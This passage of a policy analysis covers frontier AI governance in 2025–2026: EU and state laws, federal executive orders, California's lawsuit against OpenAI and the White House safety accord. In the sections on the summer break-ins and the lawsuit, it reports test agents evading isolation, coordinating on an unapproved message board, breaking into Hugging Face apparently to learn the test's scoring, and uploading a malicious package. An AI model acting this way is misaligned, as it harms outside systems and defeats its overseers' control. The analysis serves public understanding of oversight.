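|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Above 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
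| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional, but disclosed | Optional, but disclosed |
| Time to report incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

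Because the EU's threshold is lower, its strictest duties would reach about six times as many models as the state laws, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that CSIS cites. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count is probably too low, because developers often keep secret how much computing they use, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for California even though none of the three models was its own.

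Illinois approved a third law, SB 315, in 2026, the only one of the three to require outside evaluation. Mandated transparency has also won some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Washington's order against state laws

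The Trump administration wanted to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

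The order has had little visible effect on the frontier laws. It could not repeal them, since only Congress or a court can override a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois went ahead with its own law the following year. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still described the federal government as grappling with questions that California had begun to answer.

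The order may have helped persuade New York to copy California instead of writing stricter rules. This is hard to establish because the technology industry also wanted New York to follow California, and states had been moving toward milder rules since the 2024 veto. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals generally failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

After January 2025, the threat of binding rules in the United States came mostly from the states. If the order had succeeded, developers would have had one less reason to keep their promises.

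### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. It was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

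Bonta based the suit on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, a gap that Wiener called a mistake. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in fell far short of both thresholds.

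The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also reportedly admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

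Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other developers' models had also broken into outside systems during tests, so his complaint about being singled out is fair, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate.

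In the suit, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely, while failing to follow its own policies. If a court agrees, California could penalize a developer for breaking a public promise about safety, even one that no AI law required. Developers would then have more reason to trust their rivals' promises, but also more reason to promise less themselves.

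### British tests and an American request

The British institute kept testing American models after the 2025 reversal. But no British law gives it access to those models, and in September 2026 it briefly lost part of its access.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI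 declined to comment.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how a June executive order had already set up a voluntary preview for the US government, ahead of any other trusted partner.

Anthropic appears to have complied, and it had good reason to avoid another quarrel with the government that year. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, and said in its announcement that it was working with the government to expand access to domestic and foreign partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

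The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that developers could again share unreleased models with Britain without angering the White House. The restriction ended within weeks of becoming public, but it showed how much the British tests depend on American consent. The tests had continued undisturbed in 2025, while Washington was paying less attention, and stopped for at least one important model once the White House took a closer interest.

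### What other governments could replace

Getting developers to publish safety plans was the easiest part of Washington's old role to replace, and the new requirements are stronger. Developers that ignore SB 53 or the AI Act risk a fine, rather than just the bad publicity they risked by ignoring the Seoul deadline. A framework published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that its developer would have kept its Seoul promise voluntarily.

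Reporting rules in California and the EU only partly match Biden's. California receives information about incidents and the risks of companies' internal use of their models, and the EU receives a report on each model before its release. Neither has Biden's requirement that companies disclose plans for very large training runs and the location of their computing clusters. *Trust but Verify* argues that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to prepare for AI that automates AI research.

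Britain's institute was already a strong substitute for the American one in testing models. It can't replace American classified knowledge, but Britain has its own nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies and so knows much of what a tester needs. The EU's institutions and the US states have no nuclear weapons programs to draw on. The European AI Office gained the power to evaluate models itself in August 2026 but has had little time to use it.

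Foreign governments could also get American companies to sign a common text, as Britain and South Korea did in Seoul and India did in Delhi. But none of them could press the chief executives in a meeting as a US president can, because none controls the companies' federal contracts or the licenses they need to export their models. Britain may try to take a larger role anyway. In October it was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

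The European Union, Britain and the states could offer developers little protection from US antitrust law. An invitation from London or Brussels is not a defense under the Sherman Act. A state has somewhat more power, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that states may replace competition with regulation, and later decisions protect companies that follow a clear state policy under active state supervision. California could in theory have used this power to protect safety agreements between developers, but SB 53 imposes separate duties on each company and does not call for any agreement between competitors.

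The European code comes closest to joint restraint, but like the Seoul commitments it largely lets each company set its own limit.

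## The return of White House convening in 2026

For more than a year after the 2025 reversal, the White House did not ask rival developers for a joint safety commitment. It began bringing them together again in the spring of 2026, with Trump still president and David Sacks still advising him on AI. The administration disliked regulation as much as before, but models had become much better at hacking, and that summer some broke into computers without permission.

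### Mythos and the summer break-ins

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Mythos had found thousands of flaws by early June and could also work out how to exploit them, which greatly reduces the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that models like Mythos can find flaws faster than the usual system of disclosure and repair can handle.

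Officials needed the developers' help to find out what such models could do and to get them to banks, hospitals and utilities for defense before attackers had anything similar.

Mythos was dangerous mainly because of what people might do with it, but in that summer's incidents, models themselves attacked real systems that their testers had never meant them to touch. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports OpenAI's later disclosure that the model had bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

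Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. The models broke into outside systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

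A government can prepare for misuse by testing how well a model hacks and giving defenders a head start. These measures help much less against a model that attacks on its own initiative, because a high score on a hacking test doesn't show whether the model will hack without permission. In June the White House responded to Mythos with an executive order about testing, and in September it responded to the break-ins with a voluntary pact about the companies' internal controls.

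### The canceled signing

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, about two weeks after three more developers agreed to let the federal testing institute examine their models. Several companies planned to send executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he canceled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony.

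Accounts differ on what he cut from the draft. The Next Web describes the draft as a mandatory 90-day review, with formal government evaluation powers and reporting requirements similar to Biden's, and attributes the changes to industry objections. But IAPP describes the 90-day review as voluntary, and Fortune describes the whole draft as a voluntary collaboration. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the draft and the signed order nearly identical.

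Testing under the draft was probably voluntary, since none of these accounts mentions a law that would have let officials compel it. The clearest change was in the review period, which fell from 90 days to at most 30.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods are counted back from different dates. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that the draft counted back from a model's release. The signed order counts back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and electric utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January, two months before the public.

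### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems, decides which models are over the threshold. The director consults the White House's cyber and science advisers and other security officials. NIST, which houses the federal testing institute, had only a consulting role in designing the process.

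Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The order rules out using this section to require a license or any other permission to develop or release a model. It also commits the government to protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

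Developers could expect some practical help in return. The order created a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, to check reported software flaws and coordinate patches. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this work could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. But developers that took part might face probing questions about their models' design and training data, and a government store of such details could attract hackers.

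Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, thought the order was an important step because it began to build institutions the country would need as models improved. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends assigning the assessments to federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money, and publishing criteria for trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that officials need to share results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for answering them, and that developers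 have little scope to contest a decision.

Rivals also can't use a classified threshold as a common reference, as they can with NIST's published guidelines. A company that gives up 30 days of its lead can't easily find out whether its competitors are doing the same.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the testing framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. CBS News reported in September that the government had not made the framework public.

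### A voluntary order with pressure behind it

The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. But refusing had become risky, because the administration was also using compulsory powers. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require a license before each release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

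By August 2026, a developer deciding whether to share a model had seen officials stop or delay its competitors' products, regardless of what the June order ruled out. Sharing the model would therefore be weak evidence that the developer wanted the tests.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the new order and the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies as parts of the same record. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Biden's and Trump's orders are similar. Biden's reporting duty was binding and covered more dangers than Trump's framework, which is voluntary and limited to cyberattacks. Unlike Biden's reporting duty, however, Trump's framework offers officials access to the models themselves.

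### The accord of 29 September

By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had called for or supported a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had played down fears of runaway AI. Five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump invited executives from both groups to lunch at the White House.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) attributes the idea for an accord to Zuckerberg. He had sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, then sent a draft round before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

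Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and Stan gives no reason.

The text fits on one page. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

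1. *Internal controls* that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. *A dedicated internal team* that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator* that independently assesses the same controls.
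4. *An independent committee of the board* that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

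The first layer brings back the subject of models evading human control, which the administration had neglected. The Action Plan left it out of its tests for frontier models, and the June order covers only what a model can do in a cyberattack. In the accord, six companies and the president agreed that developers should monitor whether their models behave as intended. Mascellino connects the wording about hacking to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

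But the accord does not commit its signers to any joint restraint. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which was close to what Zuckerberg and Huang had been saying all month. A company could keep all four promises and still train its next model as fast as it liked, which is presumably why supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both sign it.

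### A task force and two deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. In early October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and the defense undersecretary Emil Michael are vice chairs. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, which would suit the plan Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

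The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord.

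Michael's job was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would restore some of the information officials lost when Biden's reporting duty ended, though they would hear about incidents rather than plans for large training runs. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not announce a penalty. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

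On 3 December the task force met the six companies again and agreed on dates. The White House published them that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out. By 31 December 2026, each company has to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an outside auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

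Each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

| | White House commitments, from July 2023 | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven at first, sixteen in the end; not xAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI; not Microsoft or Amazon |
| Subjects | Eight, including red-teaming, security, information sharing, watermarks and public reports | Four layers of control over a company's own models |
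| Deadlines | None for particular steps | None at first; then 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Verification | No monitoring by the government | Outside auditor, chosen by the company and reporting to its board |
| Legal threat | Officials were working toward binding rules | Accord mentions possible future laws; three strong bills in Congress by December |

The accord is much narrower than the 2023 White House commitments, and contains nothing about watermarks, bias, stolen model weights or reports to the public. But it deals with the commitments' largest weakness, which was that nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

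### The case for the accord

Sacks treated the problem as largely solved. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), he wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Trump called the pact "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

Zuckerberg was more modest, telling reporters that the companies would not stop there, but that this was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Broad support was an advantage when the industry was as divided as it was in September, since a stricter text might have attracted only the companies that already wanted one. Huang argued that "safety is how trust is earned", and the industry needed more public trust. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the meeting was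 meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and that the executives also agreed to do more for towns that objected to new data centers.

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that discussions about how to address them were continuing. Sacks and Amodei could therefore both defend the accord while disagreeing about whether anything should follow it.

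The use of outside auditors is probably the best argument for it. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program graded their own progress, and their plants did no better than those of other companies. Reports to the board could also help when executives dismiss internal safety warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had done this some months before the break-ins. Directors who had an auditor's written warning couldn't easily claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

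### The case against it

The accord has no penalties, and Trump promised the same day to "never stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). A signer that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure can hurt a company that needs federal contracts or permission to export its models, but it depends on the president's mood rather than the auditor's findings.

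Developers could also easily keep the promises without rigorous assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might judge controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her objection is sound. She recommends that auditors disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state clearly what they did not examine.

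The December deadlines leave the scope of the controls and the timing of the audits open. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, notes that nobody had fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task, receive the report two years later and still meet the December deadline.

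Rivals and the public might learn nothing from even a thorough audit, because the auditor reports to the company's board and the six companies did not promise to publish the results. The White House has not announced any public monitoring of its own.

### Pressure from Congress

The legal threat behind the accord grew after the lunch. In September, Trump opposed new restrictions and his party controlled Congress. By the time the companies agreed to deadlines, Democrats had won both houses and three serious bills on frontier AI were on the table. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government the power to block dangerous models:

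- The *SAFE AI Act*, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.
- The *MONITOR Act* would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The *FRONTIER Act* would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organizations to check models.

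OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked Congress in 2025 to override stricter state laws, but none of these bills would do so. Each bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

The companies may have accepted dates in December partly to show Congress that a law was unnecessary. But the timing also fits the plans of the task force, which had intended since October to follow up on the accord and had to finish by February whoever won the election.

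Microsoft did not sign the accord, but that month it called for more outside control than the accord provides. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the company asked for government testing of the most advanced models before release and said it was time to make this "mandatory under the rule of law". It had already agreed in May to voluntary tests by the federal institute, so whatever its reason for not signing, it doesn't appear to have been trying to avoid scrutiny.

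### What was new

Much of the accord describes what developers were already doing. Deutscher reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that the top laboratories had controls to stop their models from launching cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had also accepted outside evaluation when they signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice.

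Meta had refused to sign that code. Fourteen months later, its chief executive drafted an accord that provides for an outside auditor. The accord is less demanding than the code, since the auditor checks a company's controls rather than each new model, and no regulator reads the report. Still, Meta accepted a kind of outside review at the White House that it had not promised to the EU. Musk also signed a joint safety commitment at the White House for the first time, though xAI had accepted much more detailed ones in Seoul.

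Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not expect Meta to take part initially in the standards body they were planning, and Zuckerberg had opposed the federal version of that plan. The lunch brought him together with the plan's supporters, and he had a reason to bring his own proposal.

An executive wrote most of the accord, while officials provided the occasion and later the dates. For two months after the lunch, the six companies had a common promise but no shared timetable, and they announced a timetable only after the task force called them back. A trade association could have proposed the same dates, but the Frontier Model Forum includes neither Nvidia nor xAI.

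The accord produced no agreement to hold anything back. That week's clearest example of restraint was OpenAI's unilateral decision on 28 September, the day before the lunch, to stop the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said on television the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".
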